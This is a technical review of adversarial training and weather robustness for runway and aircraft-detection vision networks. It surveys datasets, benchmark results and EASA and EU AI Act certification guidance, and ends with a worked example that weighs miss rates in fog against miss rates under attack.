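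The adversarial search matters much more for AdA than for the weather models. AdA's average error on CIFAR-10-C was 28.4% with random weight changes and 15.5% after ten search steps. The number of adjustable values probably explains the difference. A few random draws can cover a weather model's eight settings fairly well, but they are unlikely to find a harmful change to all the weights of a network.

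### Does this training protect against norm-bounded attacks?

This training gives some protection against very small attacks but little against attacks of the size usually used in security tests. The table shows percentage accuracy under attack. The middle column gives results for adversarial noise training (with independent pixels) from Rusak and colleagues and for AdA alone from Calian and colleagues.

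| Test | Standard | Noise or AdA training | Norm-bounded adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rusak, ImageNet, L∞ 0.001 | 18.1 | 28.6 | 58.5 |
| Calian, CIFAR-10, L∞ 1/255 | 17.4 | 72.4 | 86.0 |
| Calian, CIFAR-10, L∞ 2/255 | 0.5 | 41.1 | 79.8 |
| Calian, CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 67.1 |
| Calian, ImageNet, L∞ 1/255 | 0.2 | 6.2 | not tested |

The budget in the first row is only about a quarter of a brightness step. Gaussian noise training scored 28.1% at that budget, so nearly all the protection came from training on noise rather than from choosing the noise adversarially. On CIFAR-10, the network that Calian and colleagues trained with all three methods scored 13.9% at 4/255, half the usual budget. On ImageNet, their best result at 2/255 was 1.2%.

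Neither method trains on weather itself. Calian and colleagues suggest that changing the early layers of an image-to-image network can act much like changing the input pixels, which would explain AdA's partial protection. A fog model with two settings can't imitate a pixel attack in that way, so there is little reason to expect it to give the same protection. Neither Martínez-Martínez and colleagues nor Robey and colleagues, in their main results, report norm-bounded attacks on weather-trained networks, so this expectation remains untested.

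### What the weather model leaves out

Training with G exposes a network only to the changes that G can make. In the CURE-TSR tests, the same software produced the mild weather used to build G and the severe weather used for testing, so the results probably overstate the method's benefit. Robey and colleagues also ran a better test, training CURE-TSR classifiers with a snow model learned from ImageNet-C. Random draws from that model raised accuracy in snow from 52.0% to 62.2%, while a model learned from CURE-TSR's own snow raised it to 74.5%. The gain was less than half as large when the model came from a different kind of artificial snow, and real snow could differ more.

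The result was better for darkness. Training with a brightness model learned from the German signs raised accuracy on dark CURE-TSR signs from 47.6% to 73.0%, while norm-bounded adversarial training scored 43.6%. Darkening may transfer more easily between datasets because it changes the whole image in a fairly simple way, though a night approach also involves runway lights and sensor noise.

Training can also help with types of change it didn't cover. Wong and Kolter learned G from 12 corruptions and tested on three others. Adversarial training over G scored 89.9% on those three, compared with 68.1% for standard training and 82.8% for L2 adversarial training. This benefit isn't guaranteed, since adversarial noise training improved results on snow and frost but not on fog.

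Real images can be better training data than generated ones. Wong and Kolter also used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions, to train networks that label the materials in a picture. Training directly on the photographs gave 45.2% accuracy under ordinary lighting changes, compared with 41.7% for adversarial training over the learned lighting model. Under the worst lighting an attacker could find within that model, adversarial training did better, with 35.4% accuracy compared with 27.1%.

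If G moves a runway edge by a few pixels while adding snow, the picture still shows a runway, but the labelled corner positions are wrong, and a landing network trained on it would learn a position error. Traffic signs don't have this problem. A fog equation leaves the edges in place, so it is safer than a learned image generator wherever a formula is good enough.

### Combining weather and attack training

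None of these papers shows that one network can keep the full benefit of both kinds of training. Robey and colleagues come closest with their norm-bounded adversarial training on clear and mildly degraded signs, but they don't report the trained network's accuracy under attack.

Training with several augmentations is a compromise between robustness to corruption and robustness to attack. A network trained with AdA, AugMix and DeepAugment had an average error of 7.8% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 17.4% for one trained with L2 adversarial training. Under attacks of size 2/255, however, it was 50.0% accurate, compared with 79.8% for the adversarially trained network. AugMix with RLAT also improves accuracy on corrupted images, and AdvProp largely avoids the loss of accuracy in fog, but neither result shows protection against attacks of the size considered in security work.

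A direct test would put both changes into the same objective:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ and ‖η‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, G(x, δ) + η, y) ]

Here G adds the weather and η is a pixel attack on the degraded image. This would train the network to handle an attack in fog, which neither method covers alone. It would probably work in light fog, but in dense fog an attack at 8/255 can remove most of the remaining contrast. Training can't restore that contrast, so a developer would have to accept a smaller attack budget or a shorter detection range.

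## Tests on runway and aircraft detectors

A literature search found no study that trained an aviation network adversarially and then tested it both under attack and in bad weather. One group has tested an adversarially trained runway network under attack in clear weather. Others have tested detectors of aircraft, drones and people in cloud, fog, rain or darkness, but without adversarial training or attacks.

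### Runway datasets and the weather in them

*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025) provides 14,433 training images of 32 runways. Its test set has 2,221 synthetic images of 79 other runways and 103 frames from real landing videos. All the synthetic images come from Google Earth. The main task covers only clear daylight, with no clouds or precipitation and the whole runway in view.

This restriction suits their purpose. Aircraft can already land automatically in bad weather with the help of airport equipment, but in good visibility a pilot still has to see the runway. Most non-commercial landing accidents also happen in good weather. But researchers can't use LARD to test how well a detector works in fog, and Ducoffe and colleagues publish no detector scores for any condition.

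LARD 2.0 has about 110,000 images from five sources, all showing perfect weather. Bougacha and colleagues report that a YOLOv8 detector had an average precision of 96.7% when a box needed only 50% overlap with the true one, but 81.2% at 75% overlap. So even in perfect weather, placing the box accurately is harder than finding the runway. They break the scores down by image source and by how close the aircraft is to the edge of the permitted approach path, but not by weather, because it is the same in every image.

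In their comparison of five image sources, a detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on the other four sources, while training on all five gave the best average. Only two of the five, X-Plane and Microsoft's Flight Simulator, can render controlled weather. A developer who trained on X-Plane fog alone might therefore get a detector that handles X-Plane's fog but fails on real runways for reasons unrelated to fog.

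Pal, Singh and colleagues (2024) simulated bad weather in *Vision-Language Modeling with Regularized Spatial Transformer Networks for All Weather Crosswind Landing*. Their dataset, AIRLAD, shows landings at Atlanta's main airport, with 6,340 frames (about three and a half minutes of video) each for rain, fog and snow. One network removes the weather from the image, a second rotates it so that the runway is upright, and a detector then looks for the centreline, markers and runway numbers.

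Pal and colleagues report scores only for different image rotations. Mean average precision fell from 94% on level images to 76% at 5 degrees of rotation and 32% at 15 degrees. They give no separate scores for rain, fog and snow, and do not compare scores with and without the weather removal.

Weather removal could also produce an image with a convincing runway in the wrong place. When fog leaves less than one brightness step of contrast, the network has to fill in markings whose position the image doesn't show, and all the AIRLAD images show one airport.

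### Adversarial training on runway images

The only adversarially trained runway network that the search found is the one by Li and colleagues. They use federated learning, in which several clients train on their own images and share only changes to the model. The method has four steps:

1. Pretrain a large vision transformer on 35,000 road images, because lane markings resemble runway markings.
2. Give each of five clients 2,800 LARD images. The clients freeze the pretrained weights and train only an output layer and small layers that scale and shift the network's internal features.
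3. Have each client attack its images and train on clean and attacked copies together. The two kinds of image get separate normalization, and the loss pulls their features towards each other.
4. Average the clients' updates on a central server.

The network estimates six quantities: distance along the approach, two path angles, and the aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll. These are its average errors on attacked images, in percent:

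| Training | Synthetic images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Neither adversarial nor federated | 52.5 | 59.1 |
| Federated, with the small layers | 43.9 | 48.5 |
| Adversarial only | 31.6 | 38.3 |
| Complete method | 21.4 | 29.0 |

The complete method's errors on clean images were 19.5% and 26.3%, so the attacks added only two or three percentage points. Much of that resistance comes from adversarial training, since leaving it out roughly doubles the error on attacked synthetic images.

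The strength of this protection is hard to judge. Li and colleagues used the same seven attack algorithms in training and testing, and they don't state a perturbation budget. Without one, readers can't tell whether the training was mild enough to help with corruptions or strong enough to hurt. They also don't report the clean error of the same network without adversarial training, so the training's effect on accuracy in clear air is unknown. The errors on real images are puzzling too, because LARD doesn't include the aircraft's position for its real frames.

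The study included no weather test. The network's separate normalization resembles AdvProp, which avoided most of the accuracy loss in fog in small classifiers. This network may therefore do better in fog than one with ordinary adversarial training, but that is a guess based on a different task, image classification.

### Detecting other aircraft

A detect-and-avoid system looks for nearby aircraft and steers away from them. *AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023) contains 72,000 images for this task, generated in the X-Plane flight simulator with six types of cloud cover, three aircraft types and four regions of the United States. The images are set between 08:00 and 17:00 on a January day, so a few show dusk. None show rain, fog, snow or night.

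They trained one YOLOv8 detector on the full range of conditions and another on a narrow set: light cloud or none, before 15:00, near Palo Alto. They then put both into a simulator in which every encounter would end in a near mid-air collision if the aircraft did nothing. A near collision means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. All figures are in percent:

| Condition | mAP, broad training | mAP, narrow training | Near collisions, broad | Near collisions, narrow |
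|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.6 | 76.4 | 14.3 | 16.5 |
| Clear sky | 85.6 | 68.7 | 15.8 | 18.8 |
| Overcast | 88.2 | 74.7 | 13.8 | 16.3 |
| Stratus | 78.3 | 68.4 | 14.2 | 17.4 |
| Midday | 86.6 | 79.9 | 14.0 | 14.8 |
| Late afternoon | 84.6 | 65.7 | 14.9 | 18.1 |

Broad training helped in every condition, most of all in late afternoon and under clear skies. But the narrow detector was trained on about a tenth as many images, so the conditions missing from its training may not explain the whole gap.

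Detection scores were only a rough guide to collisions. With broad training, the detector scored worst in stratus cloud, but its collision rate there was average. Clear skies had the highest collision rate, but with 1,440 encounters per cloud type, the 1.6-point difference from stratus could easily be chance. Smyers and colleagues suggest that aircraft blend into the terrain in very clear air but stand out against pale clouds. Adversarial training might likewise change mAP with little effect on safety, and only a test of the whole system would show whether it did.

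Distance affected detection more than cloud did. The broadly trained detector scored 97.9% within 150 m, 94.2% from 150 to 500 m and 71.4% beyond that. Each aircraft in the simulated encounters flies at 60 to 70 metres per second, so two aircraft meeting head-on close the last 500 m in about four seconds. The detector is therefore weakest at the distances where the aircraft have the most time to turn away.

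*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) searches for failures in AirTrack, a detect-and-avoid system that compares two successive frames. It defines 1,440 combinations of time of day, cloud, background, season and weather. A language model picks a combination, an image generator draws the scene, and the researchers' software adds a moving aircraft from recorded tracks. AirTrack then passes or fails the test. A statistical model estimates which combinations are likely to cause failures, and in some steps it picks the combination instead of the language model.

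This approach is useful because some failures may depend on combinations of conditions, which testing one condition at a time would miss. According to a sample transcript, failures occurred especially in heavy rain and fog, and one failing scene combined heavy rain with twilight, overcast skies and an industrial background. However, Martin and colleagues give no failure rate for any condition. Some failures may also come from oddities in the generated images rather than the weather they depict. In a trial on coloured digits, the search worked best when failures followed a pattern, so it may be slow to find isolated ones.

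### Drones in fog and darkness

The most detailed results by condition come from search and rescue. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, applied nine synthetic corruptions at three severities to two sets of drone photographs and measured how many people three detectors found. They chose each detector's confidence threshold on clean images and then kept it fixed, as an operator would have to. The table shows the percentage of people that YOLOv11 found at severities 1, 2 and 3:

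| Corruption | SARD (clean: 89.1) | HERIDAL (clean: 76.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Water glare | 85.9, 80.9, 66.6 | 73.9, 73.3, 65.3 |
| Smoke | 81.0, 66.7, 39.1 | 66.8, 52.8, 40.7 |
| Dust haze | 67.4, 27.3, 5.8 | 57.0, 31.5, 10.4 |
| Rain | 89.3, 88.2, 85.5 | 61.1, 34.1, 5.6 |
| Motion blur | 79.2, 61.3, 47.8 | 10.7, 1.8, 0.3 |
| Low light | 18.4, 0.7, 0.0 | 4.7, 0.0, 0.0 |

At the highest severity of low light, all three detectors detected no people in either dataset. That setting keeps 4.5% of the light, which is closer to dusk than to full darkness, and adds sensor noise and a slight blue tint. Vinaykumar and Kamasani haven't established which of these changes caused the failures. This matters for adversarial training, which tends to help with noise but hurt when contrast is low.

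Results for smoke and dust complicate the explanation that fog hurts detectors by lowering contrast. At severity 3 on SARD, smoke and dust leave almost the same overall contrast, yet YOLOv11 found 39.1% of people in smoke and 5.8% in dust. Dust also adds grain, a brown tint and a patchier pattern. An image's overall contrast is therefore not enough to predict whether a detector will work.

Rain and blur hurt detection far more on HERIDAL than on SARD, mainly because of how the benchmark scales them. It sets blur length relative to image size, so the blur is 100 pixels long on HERIDAL's large frames and 16 on SARD's small ones, although most people in both datasets are 32 to 96 pixels in size. A blur score for a runway detector would likewise need to be reported with the runway's size in pixels, which grows about twentyfold during an approach.

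Training on milder darkness raised YOLOv11's recall at the highest severity from zero to 18.8% on SARD. On the other corruptions, it raised average recall by 3.7 points for Faster R-CNN but lowered it by 4.3 for RT-DETR. On 300 real night photographs, YOLOv11 found two of 759 people before this training and four after it. Those photographs also show unfamiliar city scenes, so darkness may not explain all the misses, but the gain on synthetically darkened images didn't carry over to them.

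Fog-specific training had better results on synthetic images. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, tested a ground-based drone detector. The thickest of ten fog levels cut its mAP by 96%, with most of the loss in light to moderate fog. Training on both clear and foggy images improved detection at every fog level, by up to 32 points, but detection still collapsed in the thickest fog and clear-sky accuracy fell by 9.1%.

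The artificial fog is thickest at the centre of the image, regardless of real distance. Most of the drones are there because the camera operator was following them, so the test probably exaggerates how much fog reduces performance. Using the same artificial fog in training and testing probably also exaggerates how much the training helps.

### Conclusions that rest on other domains

In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) report an experiment fairly close to the missing one. They defend detectors that find cars in overhead images against printed patches on car roofs. They avoid adversarial training because they consider it unstable when data are scarce. Instead, they black out everything outside the labelled boxes in the training images and place random patches on the cars. This raised the detector's confidence under attack by up to 0.32 compared with other defences. Blacking out the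 background might also stop a runway detector from relying on green grass, but results from a patch defence don't show whether norm-bounded adversarial training helps in fog.

*Unadversarial Examples* (2020) optimises the pattern on a landing pad, rather than the drone's network, to make the pad easier for the network to locate in heavy simulated weather. The simulated drone then landed more reliably. Airports can't easily copy this, because runway markings are standardised.

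The conclusions about adversarial training for aircraft vision in noise, fog, low contrast and heavy rain, and about attacks in bad weather, therefore all rest on evidence from other domains. Most of that evidence comes from classifiers of photographs or traffic signs, and only a few results come from detectors.

Much of what researchers need to test these on runways already exists. LARD 2.0 stores each camera position in a file that a flight simulator can use to render the view again. A researcher could train detectors at several perturbation budgets, render the same approaches in clear air, fog and dusk, and attack the images in each condition. Bougacha and colleagues plan to add weather, night and seasons to the dataset, but not attacks.

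### How well road and web-photo results fit aircraft

A runway is much farther away than most objects in a driving test, so the same fog reduces its contrast more. In the earlier example, with visibility at 1,500 m, a car 50 m ahead would keep about 90% of its contrast. Visibility would have to fall to 75 m for the car to fade as much as the runway 1,000 m away. Driving results are therefore a better guide to runway detection when the remaining contrast is similar than when the reported visibility is.

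Targets are also small. In LARD, most runway boxes are larger than 25 × 25 pixels, but the whole image is 2,448 × 2,648. Objects in web photographs usually fill much more of the frame, so a classifier can still use one part when noise or a raindrop spoils another. An L2 budget of 0.5 is negligible when spread over a cockpit image, but an attacker who concentrates it on a 25 × 25 patch can change every value there by about three brightness steps, which may be all the contrast the runway markings have left in fog.

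Known geometry helps a landing system catch detection errors. The system can store the runway's dimensions and can usually estimate roughly where the runway should appear, so it can reject corners that don't fit. If it finds no runway where there should be one, it can warn the crew. A detect-and-avoid system has no expected position for other aircraft, so it can't distinguish a missed aircraft from an empty sky. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that their detectors mostly failed by missing people without any warning, while the remaining boxes stayed largely in place. Geometry checks are weaker against an attacker, who could shift all four corners together so that they still form a plausible runway.

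Combining successive frames helps more with sensor noise than with fog, glare or dirt. At 70 metres per second, the approach in LARD 2.0 takes about 80 seconds, or roughly 2,400 frames at 30 per second. Noise changes with every frame, so combining frames removes much of it. Fog, glare and dirt persist, so the detector is likely to repeat the same mistake. Adversarial training helps most with noise, so a system that combines frames has less to gain from it, while any loss of accuracy in fog remains. An attacker with access to the image stream can still alter every frame.

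## Which robustness aviation safety assessments should put first

Adversarial training strong enough to protect against attackers tends to reduce accuracy in fog, so a manufacturer may have to choose between a runway detector that copes better with weather and one that is harder to attack. Aviation regulators haven't ruled on that choice, but the European regulator has begun to say what evidence it expects for each kind of robustness.

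### The operational design domain

A safety assessment starts by stating the conditions in which the system has to work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses an operational domain to describe these conditions for the whole system and an operational design domain (ODD) to refine them for the learned component. In EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 2, March 2024), the ODD guides which data developers collect for training and which they monitor in service.

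For a landing system, the operational domain might be daylight approaches to paved runways in visibility of at least 1,500 m. The operational design domain (ODD) would add details that affect the network's performance, such as the runway's size in pixels, the sun's position in the frame and the level of sensor noise.

Developers can't set these limits independently. In the earlier fog example, visibility of 1,500 m left 21 brightness steps of contrast on a runway 1,000 m away. Contrast depends on the ratio of distance to visibility, so keeping 21 steps at 6,000 m, where the LARD 2.0 approaches begin, requires visibility of 9,000 m. If an ODD included detection at 6,000 m in visibility of 1,500 m, no training method could meet that requirement.

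EASA also expects developers to evaluate performance for all pairs of ODD parameters, so fog at dusk needs testing as well as fog and dusk separately. Testing pairs is a practical compromise because, with five parameters at four levels each, 16 well-chosen tests cover every pair of levels, while covering every combination would take 1,024. However, those 16 tests cover only a quarter of the possible combinations of any three parameters. A minimal set of pair tests could easily miss one failure that Martin and colleagues found in an aircraft detector, which involved heavy rain, twilight and overcast skies together.

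Attackers don't fit into this scheme because they pick whichever input does the most harm, whereas a developer can describe and sample fog, darkness and sensor noise.

### Stability and adverse conditions in EASA's guidance

The concept paper covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight (Level 2). Visual landing guidance is one of its use cases. The paper sets the same kinds of test for the trained model and the inference model, which is the trained model converted to run on the aircraft's hardware.

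| What the developer has to verify | Trained model | Inference model |
|---|---|---|
| Stability when inputs fluctuate, for example through sensor noise | LM-12 | IMP-09 |
| Robustness in adverse conditions, for example snow and fog | LM-13 | IMP-10 |
| Behaviour on inputs from outside the ODD | LM-13 | IMP-10 |
| Behaviour on "adversarial" test cases | LM-13 | Not listed |

This division fits the evidence on adversarial training quite well. The training helps most with noise and most clearly harms performance in fog, so a developer shouldn't be able to offer a good noise result as evidence of robustness to fog.

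EASA defines the adversarial test cases in LM-13 broadly, as cases that don't come from the requirements but may affect the component's expected behaviour. It suggests using an optimisation algorithm to imitate an attacker, adding the harmful inputs to the dataset and retraining the model on them. This is a form of adversarial training, although, unlike in PGD training, the attack need not run at every training step.

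EASA makes this suggestion under the same objective that gives snow and fog as examples. A developer who followed it could improve the adversarial results but make the fog results worse. The developer would therefore have to repeat the fog tests on the retrained model rather than rely on earlier results.

IMP-10 requires developers to repeat the weather tests on the inference model but doesn't list adversarial tests. This may not be a serious gap, because other objectives require developers to check that conversion preserves the model's properties and that security measures work. But an attack that failed on the trained model might succeed on the converted one, so it would be sensible to rerun the attacks after conversion.

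EASA expected its Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) research project to refine the evidence for LM-13 and IMP-10. According to an EASA (2026) overview for a meeting of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, MLEAP addressed practical methods for assessing generalisation, robustness, and whether datasets are complete and representative. The last of these matters a great deal for runway detection because neither version of the LARD dataset includes bad weather.

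### Where deliberate attacks fall

Deliberate attacks mainly come under information security, which has three objectives of its own:

- IS-01: identify the security risks that affect safety. EASA lists evasion attacks, which use small input changes to cause large output errors, along with poisoning of the training data and probing of the model through repeated queries.
- IS-02: document how the design addresses those risks.
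- IS-03: verify that the protective measures work.

For evasion attacks, IS-03 refers back to the adversarial test cases in LM-13, so a developer can use the same attack test for both the security case and the robustness case. Nothing in these objectives lets the developer replace a fog test with it, but EASA doesn't explicitly forbid that.

The safety assessment also treats the two kinds of failure differently. For ordinary errors, EASA asks developers to convert the model's measured performance, with a margin, into a probability of failure. Developers should also find the parts of the ODD where errors cluster and propose limitations or changes to the system's architecture. If a detector does badly in dense fog, for example, the manufacturer can raise the minimum visibility.

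EASA says that no known protective measure against attacks works in all cases, and that a learned component's protection may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. It therefore wants systems to fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks. A high robust accuracy score is weak evidence that a system will do so. A detector that loses the runway under attack and warns the crew may be safer than one that resists more attacks but reports a false position when it fails.

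### Rules still in draft

None of this is binding yet. EASA describes the concept paper as a first set of objectives that manufacturers can use until formal rules exist.

EASA began the formal rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, which it describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. In Halldale's aviation training article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that organisations would have to define each system's operational domain, show that training and test data represent it, verify robustness, and monitor performance in service. The proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be and rules out learning during operation, so a detector couldn't adapt to fog in flight.

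It is still undecided whether the final rules will treat noise, weather and attacks separately, but they probably will, because the terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 of the concept paper. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

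EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no human present. Both kinds of robustness matter more for Level 3 systems, because the main safeguard when a detector fails to find the runway is currently a pilot who can see it.

Meanwhile, the industry standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing a technical standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the same month, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A separate report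 on information security for AI systems is due on the same date, so the industry group is also handling attacks partly outside the main standard.

EASA's wider safety programme, the *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026), similarly separates information security from all-weather operations. It calls information security a strategic priority and includes funded research on cyber threats, while its section on all-weather operations is a placeholder for future actions. This difference doesn't mean that EASA ranks attacks above weather, because EASA had recently revised its all-weather rules and neither part of the plan is specifically about learned vision.

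The United States has published less detail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. A search found no FAA counterpart to EASA's objectives on sensor noise, fog and adversarial tests. The joint standard may eventually fill the gap, since the FAA already recognises an industry standard for conventional airborne software. The two agencies are also cooperating more closely. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reported in June that their leaders would regularly review certification pathways and flight deck automation.

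### Robustness and cybersecurity in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, separates robustness from security more sharply than EASA does. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust against errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise in their environment. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity requires protection against people who try to exploit a system's weaknesses, and it names adversarial examples, which EASA's guidance puts under both security and robustness. Fog fits the Act's robustness paragraph best, though the Act doesn't mention weather there.

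Article 15 doesn't apply directly to certified aircraft. As EASA explains, the Act applies to aviation through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law. Future aviation rules on AI safety components have to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response. Manufacturers will therefore have to meet the aviation version of those requirements, which could divide robustness and security differently from Article 15.

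The EU Council gave final approval to simplifying some of the Act's rules in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). EASA still described Article 108 as the link to aviation in its overview for the September meeting.

### The case for putting weather first

Some researchers already give weather priority. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* leaves out adversarial attacks because corruptions are more common in real data. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make a related criticism in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, where they argue that most work on defences studies an abstract game with little connection to any specific security threat. Neither paper discusses aircraft certification, but both support the view that a safety assessment should start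 with failures that are known to happen.

Aircraft are certain to encounter fog. If it affects 3% of approaches, an airline that flies 1,000 approaches a day will have fog on about 30 of them. Even a small increase in the miss rate in fog will eventually cause failures, whether or not anyone attacks the aircraft.

Attacks that make small changes to pixels, by contrast, require access to the image stream. An attacker with that access could replace the whole image, and adversarial training at 8/255 offers no protection against that. Securing the image stream would stop both attacks.

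This second argument is strong but not conclusive. A frozen or replaced image is relatively easy to notice, because it will soon stop matching the aircraft's other instruments. A change that shifts the runway's apparent position by a few pixels might pass the same checks, so attackers have a reason to keep their changes small.

The argument from frequency also has a weakness, because fog is common but rarely a surprise. Airports report visibility and pilots can see the fog, so an aircraft can use another landing aid or divert. But these options only help if someone recognises that the vision system has reached its limits. In patchy fog, the reported visibility could be acceptable while the camera image shows almost nothing. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns in Halldale that an AI system at the edge of the conditions it was designed for may stop giving answers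 or give made-up ones without telling the user.

### The case for putting worst-case tests first

A worst-case test may expose failures that ordinary testing would miss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives this as a reason to attack a model even if no attacker is expected. The paper doesn't claim that such tests should come before weather tests, but its argument is probably the best one for that order.

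Random testing takes many trials to rule out rare failures. If a detector handles n independent approaches without a miss, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/n. Demonstrating a miss rate below 2% therefore takes about 150 approaches, below 0.1% about 3,000, and below one in ten million about 30 million. Thousands of frames from one approach don't help much, because they show the same runway in the same light. A gradient-based search can find a failure in a few dozen steps.

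Unlike weather, attack methods also change in response to published defences, and tests with AutoAttack have already shown that plain PGD gave many networks inflated robustness scores. A low attack rate in the past is therefore poor evidence of a low rate in the future, particularly if a new aircraft system makes attacks more rewarding.

A norm-bounded search doesn't cover weather failures, because fog changes an image far more than the bound allows. Certificates don't solve this, since one computed on a foggy image can guarantee that small perturbations won't change a wrong prediction.

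Instead of searching over pixels, a developer could search over fog density, sun angle and rain for the combination that causes the largest position error. This would keep the main advantage of worst-case testing and apply it to conditions within the ODD. The argument about rare failures is therefore a good reason to search for the worst weather, but it does little to justify putting norm-bounded attacks ahead of weather tests.

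If attacks keep improving, the robust accuracy measured at certification will become less reliable over the aircraft's service life, which may last decades. Controlling access to the image stream and being able to update the defence may therefore matter more than the original score.

### The case for separate requirements

A third approach sets a separate requirement for each kind of robustness, and meeting one doesn't count toward meeting another. EASA comes closest to this, with separate objectives for sensor noise, adverse conditions and security in its concept paper. The AI Act also separates robustness from cybersecurity. But neither document explicitly rules out counting one kind of robustness toward another.

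The experimental evidence supports the stricter version. The same adversarial training affects performance differently in noise, in fog and under attack, and no aviation study has shown how to convert one score into another. A developer may use adversarial training to help a system pass a noise test, but the evidence that the system handles noise should come from that test.

One objection to separate requirements is that they add the cost of more images and tests to certification, which is already expensive. But some of this cost is unavoidable, because if a single test doesn't predict performance in fog, fog has to be tested separately.

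A more serious objection is that one network may be unable to meet all the requirements. The manufacturer would then have to narrow the ODD, add another sensor or improve security elsewhere in the system. That could delay useful systems, but the alternative is to approve a system with a known weakness because it did well on a different test.

Separate tests can also miss failures that occur only when two conditions combine. A detector might pass tests in fog and tests under attack in clear air, yet fail when an attacker waits for fog. Attacks in fog therefore need their own test, which EASA's coverage of ODD pairs doesn't provide because an attack isn't an ODD parameter.

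### A worked example

Suppose a manufacturer has two runway detectors. Model A had ordinary training and model B had adversarial training. The figures are invented and show the percentage of approaches on which each model misses the runway:

| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air, no attack | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Fog, no attack | 2 | 4 |
| Under attack | 90 | 40 |

If fog occurs on 3% of approaches and nobody attacks, the average miss rates are:

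- Model A: 0.97 × 0.1 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.157%
- Model B: 0.97 × 0.3 + 0.03 × 4 = 0.411%

Model B misses the runway on an extra 0.254% of approaches, and about three quarters of that comes from clear air, because clear air is so much more common. But each attack is 50 percentage points less likely to succeed against B. If attackers target a share q of approaches at random, the two models have equal averages when

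0.157(1 − q) + 90q = 0.411(1 − q) + 40q

This gives q = 0.254 ÷ 50.254, or about 0.0051. Model B is better on average only if attackers target more than about 1 in 200 approaches. At 1,000 approaches a day, that is about five attacks a day, which no airline would accept as normal. On this calculation, model A looks clearly better.

The break-even rate changes a lot with the assumptions, however:

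| Assumption | Attack rate above which B is better |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1 in 198 |
| Fog on 30% of approaches | 1 in 69 |
| Attacks only in fog, where A misses 98% and B misses 85% | 1 in 59 |
| Each miss under attack does ten times as much harm | 1 in 1,970 |

The third row reflects the finding that adversarial protection weakens in fog. If attackers wait for fog, they would have to target more than half of all foggy approaches before B was the better choice. The last row allows for attacks doing more harm than ordinary misses. An attacker could use the failure to mislead the crew, while an ordinary miss might only lead to a go-around, in which the aircraft climbs away and tries again.

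An average would be the wrong basis for the decision even if better estimates narrowed this range. Weather frequencies are reasonably stable, and a developer can look them up for each airport. But the attack rate depends on what attackers want and how well their attacks work, so choosing model A could make attacks more attractive.

Attacks can also happen all at once, because every aircraft of the same type may carry the same network. Suppose an attacker reaches all 1,000 of the airline's approaches on a single day in three years. The average attack rate is about 1 in 1,100 approaches, well below the original break-even point, so the calculation still favours model A. But on that day, A would miss the runway on about 900 approaches and B on about 400. Neither number would be acceptable, and the three-year average does not show either.

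### A minimum for each condition

Setting a separate limit for each condition avoids this problem. Suppose the regulator allows a miss rate of 0.2% in clear air, 3% in fog and 10% under attack. Model A meets the two weather limits but fails the attack limit by a wide margin. Model B fails all three. Its miss rate under attack is 50 points lower than Model A's, but this does not help it pass because 40% is still above the limit.

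In this example, model A is the better starting point, provided the manufacturer can reduce the risk of attack in another way, for example by authenticating the images sent from the camera to the network and checking the network's answer against satellite navigation and the runway's known geometry. The attack limit would then apply to the complete system, including these security measures. If B instead missed 5% under attack and only slightly exceeded the weather limits, it might be easier to improve B or restrict it to better visibility.

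A manufacturer can exclude dense fog from the ODD. It can't exclude attackers this way, but it can make attacks much harder with security measures, which do nothing about fog. Once the system is inside the ODD, it has fewer other defences against weather and sensor degradation. This is a practical reason to judge the network itself mainly on those conditions, while requiring proof that the whole system can withstand attacks.

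The system could also run both models and accept a runway that either one finds. But the same fog hides the runway from both networks, and an attack designed for one network often works on another. Both models could therefore miss the runway on up to 2% of approaches in fog and 40% under attack, no better than the better model alone. If their misses were independent, those rates would be 0.08% and 36%. Accepting either answer would also let through more false detections. EASA warns about this kind of design and asks developers who duplicate a function to check that the errors are uncorrelated.

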